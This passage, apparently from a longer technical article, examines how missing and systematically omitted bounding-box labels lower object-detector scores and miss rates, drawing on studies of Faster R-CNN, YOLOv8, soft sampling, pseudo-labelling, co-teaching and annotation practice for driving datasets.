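The deletions were not completely random, because images with a single box kept it. The detector therefore never trained on a photograph whose only object had lost its label, though real datasets may contain such photographs.

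### Why the proposal network suffers less

The two stages of Faster R-CNN choose their training examples differently. The proposal network trains on a random sample of 256 of the roughly 6,000 usable anchors in the street image. If 20 of the 6,000 lie over the unlabelled man, the sample will contain, on average, fewer than one of them. Wu and colleagues therefore expected missing labels to harm this stage only by leaving it fewer objects to learn from. When they trained the proposal network with 30% of the boxes deleted and the second stage with all the boxes, the detector performed as well as before.

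The second stage classifies a few hundred proposals, which cluster around objects because the proposal network has already discarded most of the empty road. If 15 of 300 proposals cover the man, a random sample of 128 will contain about six of those 15. A better proposal network therefore passes more unlabelled objects to the classifier, which learns to classify them as background.

The main experiments used proposals from an already trained network, so they did not measure the effect of missing labels on both stages at once. The separate test of the proposal network covered only the 30% rate.

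### How far the scores fall

A simplified calculation, not taken from Wu and colleagues, shows roughly how far the score falls. If ten pedestrians look the same to the network and three of them have no boxes, training settles where the gradients cancel, as with the ten trucks earlier. This happens at a score of 0.7, where seven upward pushes of 0.3 balance three downward pushes of 0.7.

More generally, let m be the share of such pedestrians without a box, and let w be the weight of a background example relative to an object example. The average log loss per pedestrian is

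L(s) = −(1 − m) ln s − w m ln(1 − s).

It is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

s = (1 − m) / ((1 − m) + w m).

In standard training, w is 1. The last column uses w = 0.25, the value Wu and colleagues chose for regions that overlap no labelled box.

| Share without a box (m) | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
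| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The formula assumes that omissions are random, that every pedestrian supplies the same number of training examples, and that nothing in the true background looks like these pedestrians. It also assumes that the network cannot tell labelled pedestrians from unlabelled ones and does not memorise individual images. Sampling changes the effective value of w. If the proposal network trains on every anchor over a labelled object but only 256 of 6,000 background anchors, w is about 0.04 and the score at m = 0.3 is 0.98. This may be why missing labels affected that stage so little.

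Random omissions don't change the ranking of the detections, or the average precision, because they lower every score by the same factor. Suppose that a share q of the regions with a certain appearance contains a pedestrian. With complete labels and w = 1, the score that minimises the loss is q. If a random share m of the pedestrians has no box, that score becomes q(1 − m).

Missing labels lower the scores while the threshold stays fixed, which causes the same problem as halving the scores did in the street image. With 30% of labels missing, the score of the child behind the van falls from 0.64 to 0.45, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports her, while the litter bin, at 0.504, still passes.

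Wu and colleagues compared a detector trained on all boxes with one trained on 70% of them, measuring mAP at a series of detection thresholds. The gap was small at low thresholds and widened as the threshold rose. In example images from a detector trained with 40% of the boxes deleted, the scores were clearly lower but the boxes still fitted the objects well. They advised engineers to tune the threshold separately for each class. The false background examples also made the ranking somewhat worse, lowering mAP by 2.5 points when 30% of the boxes were deleted.

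Wu and colleagues also checked for memorisation. They reasoned that if the detector had learned to treat every object without a box as background, its mAP on the training images could not have exceeded 70%. It was 84%, which rules out complete memorisation but not partial memorisation. In their interpretation, labelled objects received very high scores and unlabelled ones only "relatively high" scores, whereas a network that could not distinguish the two groups would have scored them equally.

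### Later tests with other detectors and datasets

Researchers have studied wrong class labels in image classification far more than annotation errors in object detection. *Rethinking Annotation for Object Detection* (2024) notes that only a few studies estimate how much annotation errors affect detectors. Two studies that deliberately inserted errors support parts of the claim by Wu and colleagues and cast doubt on other parts.

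Michielsen (2024), in *Every human makes mistakes*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, deleted between 10 and 50% of the training boxes in three datasets. The main detector was YOLOv8, a one-stage design that predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. Performance was measured with a stricter form of mAP, which averages over IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and so rewards tightly fitting boxes. On PASCAL VOC, this score fell from 0.541 to 0.519 with 30% of the boxes missing and to 0.462 with 50% missing. The relative losses, 4% and 15%, are close to the 6% and 15% in the earlier experiment. This agreement is encouraging because the detector and the measure were both different. However, Michielsen started from a network already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that also has labelled people and cars, and this may have reduced the losses.

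Faster R-CNN did worse than YOLOv8 when 10% of the boxes were missing, losing 12% of its mAP. At 30 and 40%, its losses were within YOLOv8's range of variation. Michielsen trained Faster R-CNN only once at each rate, so the drop at 10% may be partly chance.

YOLOv8's largest loss from missing labels was on VisDrone, a collection of aerial images in which many people and vehicles are tiny. With half of the boxes missing, mAP fell from 0.246 to 0.174, a loss of 29%. Michielsen concludes that missing labels do more harm when objects are small, but warns that this rests on single runs. The comparison also doesn't isolate object size, because VisDrone has about 54 labelled objects per image while PASCAL VOC has just over two, and its images are taken from the air instead of from the ground. Deleting small and large boxes separately from the same images would be a better test. The score formula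 above has no term for size, so it wouldn't explain why random omissions harm small objects more, if they do. One possibility is that networks need more examples to learn small objects.

In *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques* (2023), Chan, Gujarati and colleagues inserted five kinds of error into real traffic photographs, simulated street scenes and chest X-rays. The errors were missing labels, misplaced boxes, redundant boxes, confusions between similar classes and confusions between unrelated classes. They trained each detector 20 times per setting. Inserting one error into each of 10% of the traffic photographs made no measurable difference, because it affected only 1.4% of the labels. When they altered 10% or 30% of all labels, every kind of error except redundant boxes significantly harmed the detectors' performance.

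Chan and colleagues argue that mAP hides much of this harm, because it penalises a detector as much for calling a bus a train as for calling a person a train. Their alternative, Object Precision Delta (OPD), gives false detections double weight when the detector confuses broad groups, such as people and vehicles, and half weight when it confuses classes within a group. It also leaves out objects that a detector trained on clean labels got wrong. With 10% wrong class labels in the traffic photographs, mAP fell from 0.43 to 0.39, while OPD fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

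OPD is still computed from the precision-recall curve, so it depends on ranking, as mAP does. If missing labels lowered every score by the same factor, neither measure would change. The study adds evidence that mAP can fail to reflect serious confusions, but it does not test the problem with fixed thresholds.

Chan and colleagues also reported that one-stage detectors were more robust than Faster R-CNN in images with many objects, but the evidence is mixed. A YOLOv3 detector did best on the traffic photographs, which had 7.2 objects per test image, but Faster R-CNN already trailed there before any errors were inserted. Faster R-CNN did better on the chest X-rays, which had 5.4 objects per image, and on the simulated scenes, which had 1.4.

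Research on real annotation errors also gives mixed results. Hussain, Ullah and colleagues (2026) surveyed errors in detection datasets in *Quality over quantity* and concluded that these errors, especially misplaced boxes, can greatly affect training and evaluation. But researchers who relabelled a set of driving images for *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* found that removing clear errors helped only some of the three networks they tested.

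The robustness that Wu and colleagues reported thus holds best for random omissions in photographs with a few fairly large objects. A street scene with distant pedestrians partly resembles VisDrone images, so the small loss on PASCAL VOC is a poor guide to how much a driving detector's scores would fall.

### Training methods that concentrate on difficult examples

Most of an image is easy background, so several training methods focus on the regions that the network gets wrong. This helps when the labels are right, but if some are missing, the regions the network seems to get most wrong may be unlabelled objects.

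Online hard-example mining calculates the loss for many regions and trains only on those where it is highest. If the network gives the unlabelled man a probability of 0.7 for pedestrian and 0.3 for background, his loss as a background example is 1.20. A patch of road with a background probability of 0.98 has a loss of only 0.02, so the mining step will select the man and skip the road. If it selects unlabelled pedestrians three times as often as labelled ones, w rises to 3 and the formula gives a score of 0.44 at m = 0.3, instead of 0.70.

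Focal loss keeps all regions but multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the recorded class and γ is usually 2. The man's loss is multiplied by 0.49 and the road patch's by 0.0004, which raises the ratio between them from about 60 to about 73,000. For m = 0.3, with equal weight on objects and background, the score that minimises the loss, found numerically, is 0.58.

Wu and colleagues warned against both methods for these reasons, but did not test them. Later experiments on focal loss only partly support the warning. Adhikari (2022), in *Computer Assisted Image Labeling for Object Detection Using Deep Learning*, studied how one-stage detectors respond to label errors. According to Michielsen's summary of this line of work, frequent errors hurt focal loss more than ordinary cross-entropy, but larger values of γ made it more robust. At extreme values of γ, the error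 rate no longer affected the detector.

A possible reason, based on the same arithmetic, is that a larger γ pulls the best score for look-alike objects towards 0.5, whatever share of them has no label. Even with γ = 2, raising m from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the score only from 0.58 to 0.46, whereas cross-entropy lowers it from 0.70 to 0.40. This makes the scores more stable but less informative.

Chan and colleagues used focal loss with Faster R-CNN and found it fairly robust to missing labels. It reduced false detections but also lost some correct ones. With no errors inserted, mAP was lower with focal loss than without it, at 30.6% against 34.6% on the traffic photographs and 65.8% against 74.1% on the simulated scenes. An engineer who chose focal loss for its tolerance of errors would therefore need to check whether it still finds more pedestrians than standard training at the error rate in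 their data.

### Giving doubtful background less weight

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy called soft sampling, which weights each background region by its overlap with labelled boxes. A region that partly overlaps a labelled object probably shows a piece of that object and its surroundings, and in PASCAL VOC such regions seldom contain a second object. The background label is less reliable for a region far from every labelled box, because an annotator may have missed an object there. Soft sampling gives background regions with no overlap a weight of about 0.25 and raises the weight steeply as the overlap increases.

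Soft sampling brought mAP to 78.2% with 30% of the boxes deleted, 76.8% with 40% and 73.5% with 50%. Each value is within about one point of the mAP that Wu and colleagues got when they used their knowledge of the deleted boxes to remove the false background examples. Soft sampling doesn't need that knowledge, and it takes only one round of training.

Discarding the doubtful regions altogether worked less well. One detector trained only on background regions with an IoU of at least 0.1 with a labelled box, a rule much like Girshick's original. Its mAP at the 30% rate was 74.7%, two points below standard training. It did better than standard training only at the 50% rate, with 71.4% against 69.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that a detector trained this way never learns from misleading background elsewhere in the image, such as a bottle that resembles a pedestrian.

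They repeated the comparison on 50 classes from Open Images, a large dataset in which annotators had left many objects without boxes. Standard training scored 42.6%, discarding distant background scored 40.1%, and soft sampling scored 45.9%. This shows that soft sampling can help when annotators miss objects as well as when boxes are deleted at random.

The lower weight also applies to true background. If one in ten regions of a certain kind contains a pedestrian, standard training with complete labels would give those regions a score of 0.10, but training with w = 0.25 would give them 0.31. Some of the recovered confidence therefore comes with higher scores for lamp posts and litter bins, and the detection threshold still needs tuning. Crowds are another weak point. If an unlabelled child stands directly beside a labelled adult, the region around the child may overlap the adult's box enough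 to count as trustworthy background.

A variant uses the detector's own scores in place of overlap. Wu and colleagues trained a detector once, found background regions that it scored highly, and reduced the weight of those regions in a second round of training. The results were slightly worse, at 78.0%, 75.9% and 72.6%. They did not try the variant on Open Images, where they considered the first detector too inaccurate to identify missing objects.

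Methods designed for other labelling errors may not help with missing boxes. *ELDET* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the tendency of networks to learn correct labels before wrong ones, but it addresses wrong class labels and misplaced boxes. Chan and colleagues found that a method that selects better training boxes handled those two kinds of error but not missing labels, which left it fewer good examples to choose from. Combining three detectors by majority vote was the most robust approach overall in their study, although running all three in a car takes a lot of computing power.

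### Filling the gaps with the detector's own predictions

Unlike soft sampling, pseudo-labels can in principle replace the examples that missing labels remove. Pseudo-labels are a detector's own confident predictions, which training treats as if an annotator had drawn them. A correct pseudo-label turns a false background example back into an object example, which repairs both effects of the missing box.

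Missing labels lower the scores used to decide which predictions to add as labels. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a missing box only if the detector's score exceeds 0.9. By the formula above, if 30% of look-alike objects had no label, the detector would score such objects at about 0.70, so none of the missing boxes would be added. A lower threshold would add more of the missing boxes, but also more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues caution that automatic correction depends on the reliability of the first model and can amplify its errors.

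Pototzky, Kirschner and colleagues (2021), in *Training Object Detectors if Only Large Objects are Labeled*, developed a method for when annotators label only the largest objects to save money. During training, the current network makes predictions on each full-size image. Predictions that score above 0.5 and do not largely overlap an existing box become pseudo-labels. The method then shrinks the image, along with its labels and pseudo-labels, and trains the network on the smaller copy, so a pedestrian who was large in the original becomes an example of a small one. As the network learns to find smaller pedestrians, it supplies pseudo-labels for them too. The method also excludes from the loss any anchors smaller than those that match a labelled or pseudo-labelled object in the image, because the smaller anchors might cover a pedestrian who has no box.

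They tested it on CityPersons, a pedestrian detection dataset, and measured the miss rate. This is the share of pedestrians the detector misses, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms, so lower is better.

| Training on CityPersons | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Largest half of pedestrians labelled, standard training | 37.2% |
| The same labels, with anchors over unlabelled pedestrians excluded | 21.7% |
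| The same labels, with pseudo-labels, shrinking and excluded anchors | 13.8% |
| All pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall labelled, standard training | 18.4% |
| The same, with smaller pedestrians and other doubtful areas excluded | 11.7% |

The second row requires knowing where every unlabelled pedestrian is, but the pseudo-labels do better without that information. This fits how the loss divided in PASCAL VOC, where removing false background did not replace the lost examples.

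Standard training on all of the pedestrian labels had a miss rate of 11.7% when pedestrians under 50 pixels were marked as ignore regions, areas that do not count in training. This is the better comparison for the method, which had only half of the pedestrians labelled. The method seems to beat the 18.4% from an earlier run of standard training, but that run treated the small pedestrians as background.

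Adding pseudo-labels barely changed the miss rate unless the images were shrunk. The rate fell only from 49.1% to 48.5% without shrinking, but from 37.2% to 15.7% with it, and excluding the small anchors brought it down further to 13.8%. The benefits were smaller on COCO, which has 80 classes. With the largest half of the objects labelled, mAP rose from 24.9% to 27.8%, compared with 35.8% when all objects had labels.

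Pototzky and colleagues could exclude small anchors because they knew the rule that determined which labels were missing. Annotators who occasionally overlook pedestrians follow no such rule. Shrinking can also make a large pedestrian small, but it can't produce examples of pedestrians half hidden by a van, which a detector used on the road must also find.

Without a technique such as shrinking, pseudo-labels are likely to be scarcest for small objects. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) used detectors to look for missing pedestrians and found that the detectors seldom predicted small pedestrians, because their training data contained few. Having people check every image would avoid this dependence on the detector but take far more work.

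The shortage worsens if annotators skip small objects more often than large ones. Suppose they omit 10% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones. By the formula, the nearby ones score 0.90 and the distant ones 0.40, so a pseudo-label threshold of 0.5 restores missing labels only for nearby pedestrians. The ranking also changes, because the two groups' scores no longer shrink by the same factor. Kognic's *Why more training data cannot make up for poor annotations* describes an experiment in which a detector learned this kind of size-dependent omission from its labels.

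## The same road images labelled by two teams: systematic omissions are learned

Kognic, a Swedish company that sells annotation services, wanted to know whether real annotators make random or systematic errors. It took 3,000 images, recorded by a car's front camera on highways and in cities, which its own annotators had already labelled for a client. Those annotators had trained for the task, followed a written guideline and worked under statistical quality checks. Kognic then had the same images labelled by a second team of professional annotators, who had no training in the guideline or the type of box used.

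Kognic trained one detector on each set of labels, using the software library Detectron2. It tested both detectors on new images that it had labelled to the first team's standard.

| | Trained team | Untrained team |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes drawn on the 3,000 images | 55,930 | 44,311 |
| Boxes predicted on the new images | 39,544 | 34,028 |
| AP on the new images | 40.0 | 37.9 |
| AP in cross-validation on the team's own labels | 39.4 | 39.3 |

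The untrained team drew 21% fewer boxes than the trained team, and its detector predicted 14% fewer. The largest difference in a single image was 91 boxes, because the trained team had labelled a car park beside a highway and the untrained team had ignored it. Small boxes made up a larger share of both the trained team's labels and its detector's predictions. Nearly all the disagreements concerned small, distant objects, and the teams rarely disagreed about what was directly in front of the car. This is only partly reassuring, because a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop under the firm braking assumed earlier, so a distant pedestrian can be salient.

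The detectors also reproduced the way each team drew its boxes. When part of an object was out of sight, the annotators had to estimate where it ended. The two teams did this differently, and the detectors' boxes differed in the same ways.

### Why the equal scores point to systematic errors

For cross-validation, Kognic divided each set of labels into five parts, trained a detector on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing. Each detector was therefore tested on labels from the same team that made its training labels.

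If the untrained team had skipped about a fifth of the objects at random, no detector could predict which ones. It would find skipped and labelled cars alike, and each detection of a skipped car would count as false. With 44,311 boxes instead of 55,930, precision would fall to 79% of its former value at every level of recall. AP would fall in proportion, from 39.4 to about 31, even before any harm from training on faulty labels. This is a simplified estimate and not Kognic's own, but the measured AP of 39.3 is far above it.

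If the team instead skipped recognisable kinds of object, such as distant cars, the detector could learn to skip them too. Its output would then agree with the test labels, so the omissions would lower its score only on labels from another source, as happened with the new images.

The near-equality does not rule out additional random errors in the second set of labels. Small objects are harder to detect than large ones, so a test with fewer of them is easier, which may have raised the second detector's score about as much as random errors lowered it. However, this explanation also requires the team to have skipped small objects more often.

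The counts of predicted boxes are weaker evidence, because they depend on a detection threshold that Kognic does not report. Random omissions lower every score, as the PASCAL VOC experiment showed, and small objects usually have low scores already. Random omissions alone could therefore push many small objects below the threshold.

The comparison of individual boxes can also count a small difference in box placement as a missed object. Kognic treated two boxes as the same object only if their IoU exceeded 0.7. The distant pedestrian's box in the street image measures 8 by 20 pixels, so a sideways shift of two pixels reduces the IoU to 0.6. The comparison would then count her twice, once as an object that only the first team found and once as an object that only the second team found. For the woman on the kerb, the same shift leaves an IoU of 0.90. Some of the disagreement over distant objects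 is therefore probably about where to draw the box. The total number of boxes and their sizes do not depend on this matching rule.

Kognic also does not say whether it kept images from the same drive together when it divided the dataset into five parts. If it did not, the same unlabelled cars may have appeared in both training and test images, and memorising them could have raised the scores.

Kognic concludes that its customers should not rely on more data to make up for poor labels. Kognic sells labels, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The evidence is a single experiment published on the company's website without outside review. Kognic does not report how much results varied between training runs, so chance may explain part of the 2.1-point gap on the new images.

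Finally, the untrained team may have consistently followed a different convention instead of making errors. Ignoring a car park beside a highway, for example, is a defensible choice. Because the labels on the new images followed the trained team's guideline, the gap partly measures agreement with that guideline.

### Detectors learn the habits of their annotators

A fuller comparison would test each detector on both teams' labels. Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023) did this for COCO in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*. They work at Sama, which also sells annotation and had relabelled all 123,287 training and validation images. They trained the same Faster R-CNN design on the original labels and on Sama's.

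Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, made a similar comparison with the Caltech pedestrian dataset, video recorded from a car in Los Angeles. They relabelled the images and also made an intermediate "pruned" set. For the pruned set, they kept the original position of every box shared by the old and new labels, added the pedestrians missing from the old labels, and turned doubtful old boxes into ignore regions.

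| Training labels | Tested on original labels | Tested on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | AP 40.3 | AP 39.1 |
| COCO, relabelled by Sama | AP 38.4 | AP 40.9 |
| Caltech, original | Miss rate 28.6% | Miss rate 33.0% |
| Caltech, pruned | Miss rate 23.9% | Miss rate 25.9% |
| Caltech, new | Miss rate 31.7% | Miss rate 25.7% |

Each COCO detector scored best on labels from the source it was trained on. Zimmermann and colleagues say that neither set of labels is better, and attribute the differences to annotation style. They also scored one set of labels against the other, as if the first were a detector's output and the second the truth. The AP was only 47 to 48, so a detector that imitated one team perfectly would still score poorly on the other's labels. A difference of two points, as in Kognic's experiment, could therefore arise even if neither team was careless.

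Style cannot explain all of the Caltech results, because the pruned labels improved the detector even when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the original labels, where the miss rate fell from 28.6% to 23.9%. If the original and new labels had differed only in style, moving away from the original style should have raised that miss rate. The fully new labels did raise it, because they also moved the boxes. Almost all of the improvement on the new labels came from removing clear errors.

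The original Caltech boxes also had systematic position errors. Annotators had drawn boxes in some video frames, and software had filled in the frames between them along a straight line. People bob up and down as they walk, so many boxes sat slightly too high or too low. The detectors learned these errors too. A detector trained on the original labels had a median IoU of 0.80 with the original boxes and 0.77 with the new ones, while one trained on the new labels had 0.76 and 0.85. These detectors were boosted decision forests, which combine many simple decision rules. Zhang and colleagues note that this method is inherently sensitive to labelling errors, so the size of the effect may differ in convolutional networks.

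Results from other work on COCO are mixed. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) found that detectors trained on Sama's labels scored about as well as those trained on the original labels, while corrections suggested by a software tool gave the best scores. In *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), models trained on refined object outlines learned faster and outscored larger models trained on the old outlines. *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) used software to add more than 200,000 labels for small objects and reports that models improved as a result. However, when the test labels come from the same process as the new training labels, some of the gain may come from models learning that process's labelling style.

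### Leaving out small or hidden pedestrians

In standard training, the earlier formula gives look-alike pedestrians a score of 1 − m, where m is the share of them without a box. Suppose annotators leave out 2% of nearby pedestrians and 60% of distant ones. The network can tell the two groups apart by size, so it learns to score nearby pedestrians 0.98 and distant ones 0.40. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the nearby pedestrians and none of the distant ones.

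If half of the pedestrians are distant, 31% of all labels are missing. If the same number of omissions were spread at random, every pedestrian would score 0.69 and pass the threshold.

The omissions also distort the ranking. A nearby shape that turns out to be a pedestrian half the time scores 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, so it ranks above a distant figure who is certainly a pedestrian.

With ten times as many images from the same annotators, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled distant pedestrians would both grow tenfold, so the score would stay at 0.40. More data only reduces the influence of chance. The share of distant pedestrians with a box would usually be between 0.30 and 0.50 if the training set had 100 of them, and between 0.39 and 0.41 if it had 10,000.

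If an engineer had some of the images relabelled so carefully that only 5% of their distant pedestrians lacked a box, the score would pass 0.5 once those images made up about 18% of the training set. The engineer could instead lower the threshold for small boxes, but would first need a carefully labelled sample to estimate the omission rate. A lower threshold cannot help if annotators omitted every pedestrian below a certain size, because the score then tends to zero.

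These figures depend on the formula's assumptions, but an experiment on a pedestrian dataset gave results in the same direction. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes more than 238,000 people labelled in about 47,300 images from 31 European cities. The researchers trained versions of Faster R-CNN after removing some kinds of pedestrian from the training labels. They marked the removed pedestrians as ignore regions, so the detector was not trained to recognise them or to treat them as background. The table gives the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians (over 40 pixels tall and less than 40% hidden), small ones (30 to 60 pixels tall) and partly hidden ones (40 to 80% hidden).

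| Pedestrians kept in training | Ordinary | Small | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 pixels tall, up to 40% hidden | 7.3% | 16.6% | 52.0% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, up to 40% hidden | 7.4% | 23.4% | 50.8% |
| At least 20 pixels tall, up to 80% hidden | 8.1% | 17.1% | 33.9% |

Removing pedestrians between 20 and 40 pixels tall raised the miss rate for small pedestrians from 16.6% to 23.4% and hardly changed it for ordinary ones. Removing partly hidden pedestrians raised the miss rate for that group from 33.9% to 52.0% and slightly lowered it for ordinary pedestrians. An engineer who looked only at the results for ordinary pedestrians would have no reason to include the difficult cases.

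Real omissions should do more harm than this, because the regions over unlabelled pedestrians become background examples in training. In a study by Braun and colleagues, ignore regions covered people under 20 pixels tall, indistinct groups and doubtful cases. When they trained a detector without treating these regions specially, its miss rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9% for ordinary pedestrians and from 22.8% to 24.5% for small ones.

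Annotators seem to omit difficult objects more often than easy ones. When Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four public datasets, most of the objects they added were small, partly hidden or crowded together. No such dataset gives an omission rate for every distance, so the 2% and 60% above are only illustrative.

### When more data helps

Experiments on random errors explain why many engineers expect more data to make up for poor labels. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) describes adding more and more randomly labelled images to a fixed number of correctly labelled ones. On handwritten digits, a convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. On CIFAR-10, a much deeper network reached 85% with ten randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one.

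Random labels are sometimes right by chance. With ten classes and 100 random labels per correct one, an image of a given digit has the right label about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times. With enough examples, the random labels roughly cancel out, and that small lead is enough because a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score.

The amount of data needed grows with the error rate. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in total) when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and 10,000 (510,000 in total) when the ratio was fifty to one. Beyond that point, extra data brought little improvement.

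Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular wrong classes. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved a related result in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* for errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong class. With K classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes but only 50% for two.

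These results do not cover omissions that depend on an object's size, because the errors that Rolnick and colleagues inserted could depend on the class but not on the individual image. In the example above, 60% of distant pedestrians count as background, so the wrong answer is the most common one for them, even though 69% of all pedestrians have a box. A detector with a fixed threshold also needs a high score to report an object, whereas a classifier can be right with a score of 0.11 if every other class scores 0.10.

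In *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, Chadwick and Newman (2019) deleted boxes at random from KITTI, a set of driving images, and trained a detector on the same 5,985 images each time. Average precision for cars fell from 0.629 with every box in place to 0.593 with a quarter missing and 0.518 with half missing, so the detector tolerated random omissions fairly well. Kognic cites the paper as evidence that more data makes up for random errors in detection, but the experiment did not test this because the number of images never changed.

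Chadwick and Newman's results suggest that their remedy, co-teaching, helps less with systematic errors than with random ones. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. Chadwick and Newman adapted the method to select individual objects instead of whole images. When they combined missing, misplaced and invented boxes at a 50% rate, co-teaching raised AP from 0.317 to 0.605. When they trained on road images labelled by another detector, whose errors are unlikely to be random, it raised AP only from 0.302 to 0.327, measured against hand-made labels.

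Co-teaching depends on wrong labels having high losses. Chadwick and Newman point out that this requires the errors to be in the minority, because otherwise they form the dominant pattern. If 60% of distant pedestrians have no box, the boxes on the other 40% produce the high losses, and co-teaching may discard these correct labels. This limitation still matters because *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) has since adapted the approach to a one-stage detector trained on labels from vision-language models.

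The detector trained on automatic labels scored 0.528 against further automatic labels and 0.302 against hand-made ones. The hand-made labels covered only a subset of the test images, which may have been harder, so the gap does not measure label errors alone. But it matches Kognic's experiment, where the detector also did better on labels from the same source as its training labels.

EuroCity Persons provides a more direct comparison of random and systematic errors, though for false boxes instead of missing ones. Braun and colleagues added false pedestrian boxes at random places, equal to 20% of the real ones, and the miss rate stayed at 9.4%. With 50%, it rose to 9.9%. When they instead added false boxes around things that a partly trained detector had mistaken for pedestrians, equal to 10% of the real ones, the miss rate rose to 12.7%.

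They also deleted a quarter of the real boxes at random, which raised the miss rate to 11.7%. Training on three-quarters of the data with all its boxes gave 10.0%. In this large dataset, then, most of the harm came from false background examples rather than from having fewer pedestrians to learn from. They tested the warning about hard-example mining on another detector design. Deleting a quarter of the boxes raised its miss rate by 3.0 points with mining and 1.7 points without it.

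Detectors kept improving as Braun and colleagues added well-labelled training data, although each further gain required a larger increase. Label quality still mattered in a larger dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on about ten times the usual amount of Caltech data with the original labels, and it missed 17.2% of pedestrians on the new test labels. Replacing a tenth of the training labels with new ones, and using those to realign the boxes in the rest, reduced this to 13.0%.

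### Where systematic errors come from

The interview study by Saeeda and colleagues, led from Chalmers University of Technology, describes how such errors arise in the car industry. A carmaker usually buys its perception system from a supplier, which may in turn buy labelled images from another company. The 19 interviews covered all three kinds of company and produced more than 50 hours of recordings. Two researchers independently sorted the transcripts by topic, then resolved their differences. They dropped any problem that came up three times or fewer, and four industry experts reviewed the resulting list of 18 error types.

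| Group | Error types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, missing feedback loop, privacy and compliance omissions, omitted edge cases, selection bias, poorly synchronised sensors |
| Accuracy | Wrong class labels, badly fitting boxes, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, errors caused by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, ignorance of the data's purpose, poor hand-offs between teams, limited review and logging, lack of standards, labels that do not match across sensors |

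The list mixes errors in the labels with faults in the process that produces them. It has no separate entry for an object without a box. The closest entry is omitted edge cases (rare or ambiguous situations). One of the researchers works at Kognic, the company behind the two-team experiment, so the study is not fully independent of that company. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) gives further details from the same interviews, so the two papers are one body of evidence.

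Several experts described trouble labelling objects that are hard to see. One said it was initially unclear how to label objects when visibility was poor, and another said annotators interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts in different ways. The researchers list unclear rules for partly hidden objects among the causes of badly fitting boxes, which is consistent with Kognic's finding that its two teams estimated hidden edges differently. An unclear rule produces scattered errors if each annotator reads it differently, but systematic ones if a whole team settles on the same reading. When annotators at Sama were instructed to ignore objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, some deleted the existing labels for such objects and others left them alone.

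Longer instructions are not necessarily clearer. One expert argued that nobody should have to read 140 pages to understand a guideline, while another said a concise guideline cannot cover every situation.

The researchers name fatigue as a cause of missing attributes, wrong class labels and badly fitting boxes. Saeeda and colleagues report that deadlines add to the problem, with annotators skipping edge cases to meet quotas and one team cutting its manual checks from 10% of the labels to 5%. The experts linked such shortcuts to missed pedestrians who were partly hidden. The shortcuts are a plausible source of systematic omission, but the interviews do not provide error rates to confirm this.

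Annotation tools can have a similar effect. One expert complained that the tools lack ready-made settings for rare cases, such as partly hidden pedestrians at night. Others described unstable displays that shifted or corrupted boxes. Annotators who trust automatic suggestions too readily are also likely to miss small pedestrians that the software misses.

A quality expert at an annotation company said that teams without feedback repeat their mistakes because they cannot adjust their approach during a project. A carmaker's requirements may also pass through several companies and reach the annotators incomplete or altered, and annotators often do not know what the labels are for. An annotator who does not know that the images will train a braking system has little reason to spend time on a pedestrian twenty pixels tall.

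## Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet: why small and partly hidden objects are missed

A detector can miss a distant pedestrian even if annotators labelled every distant pedestrian in its training set, so an engineer needs to know which part of the detector failed before blaming the labels. Miller and colleagues developed a procedure for this and applied it to Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Faster R-CNN has the two stages described earlier, while RetinaNet has no proposal network and classifies every anchor directly. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, RetinaNet therefore classifies 163,206 candidate regions, compared with 1,000 for Faster R-CNN.

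Miller and colleagues trained both detectors on COCO and tested them on 4,952 further images, which contain 36,335 labelled objects in 80 classes. They counted an object as missed if no detection had the right class, a confidence score of at least 0.3 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the label. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%.

### Five ways to lose an object

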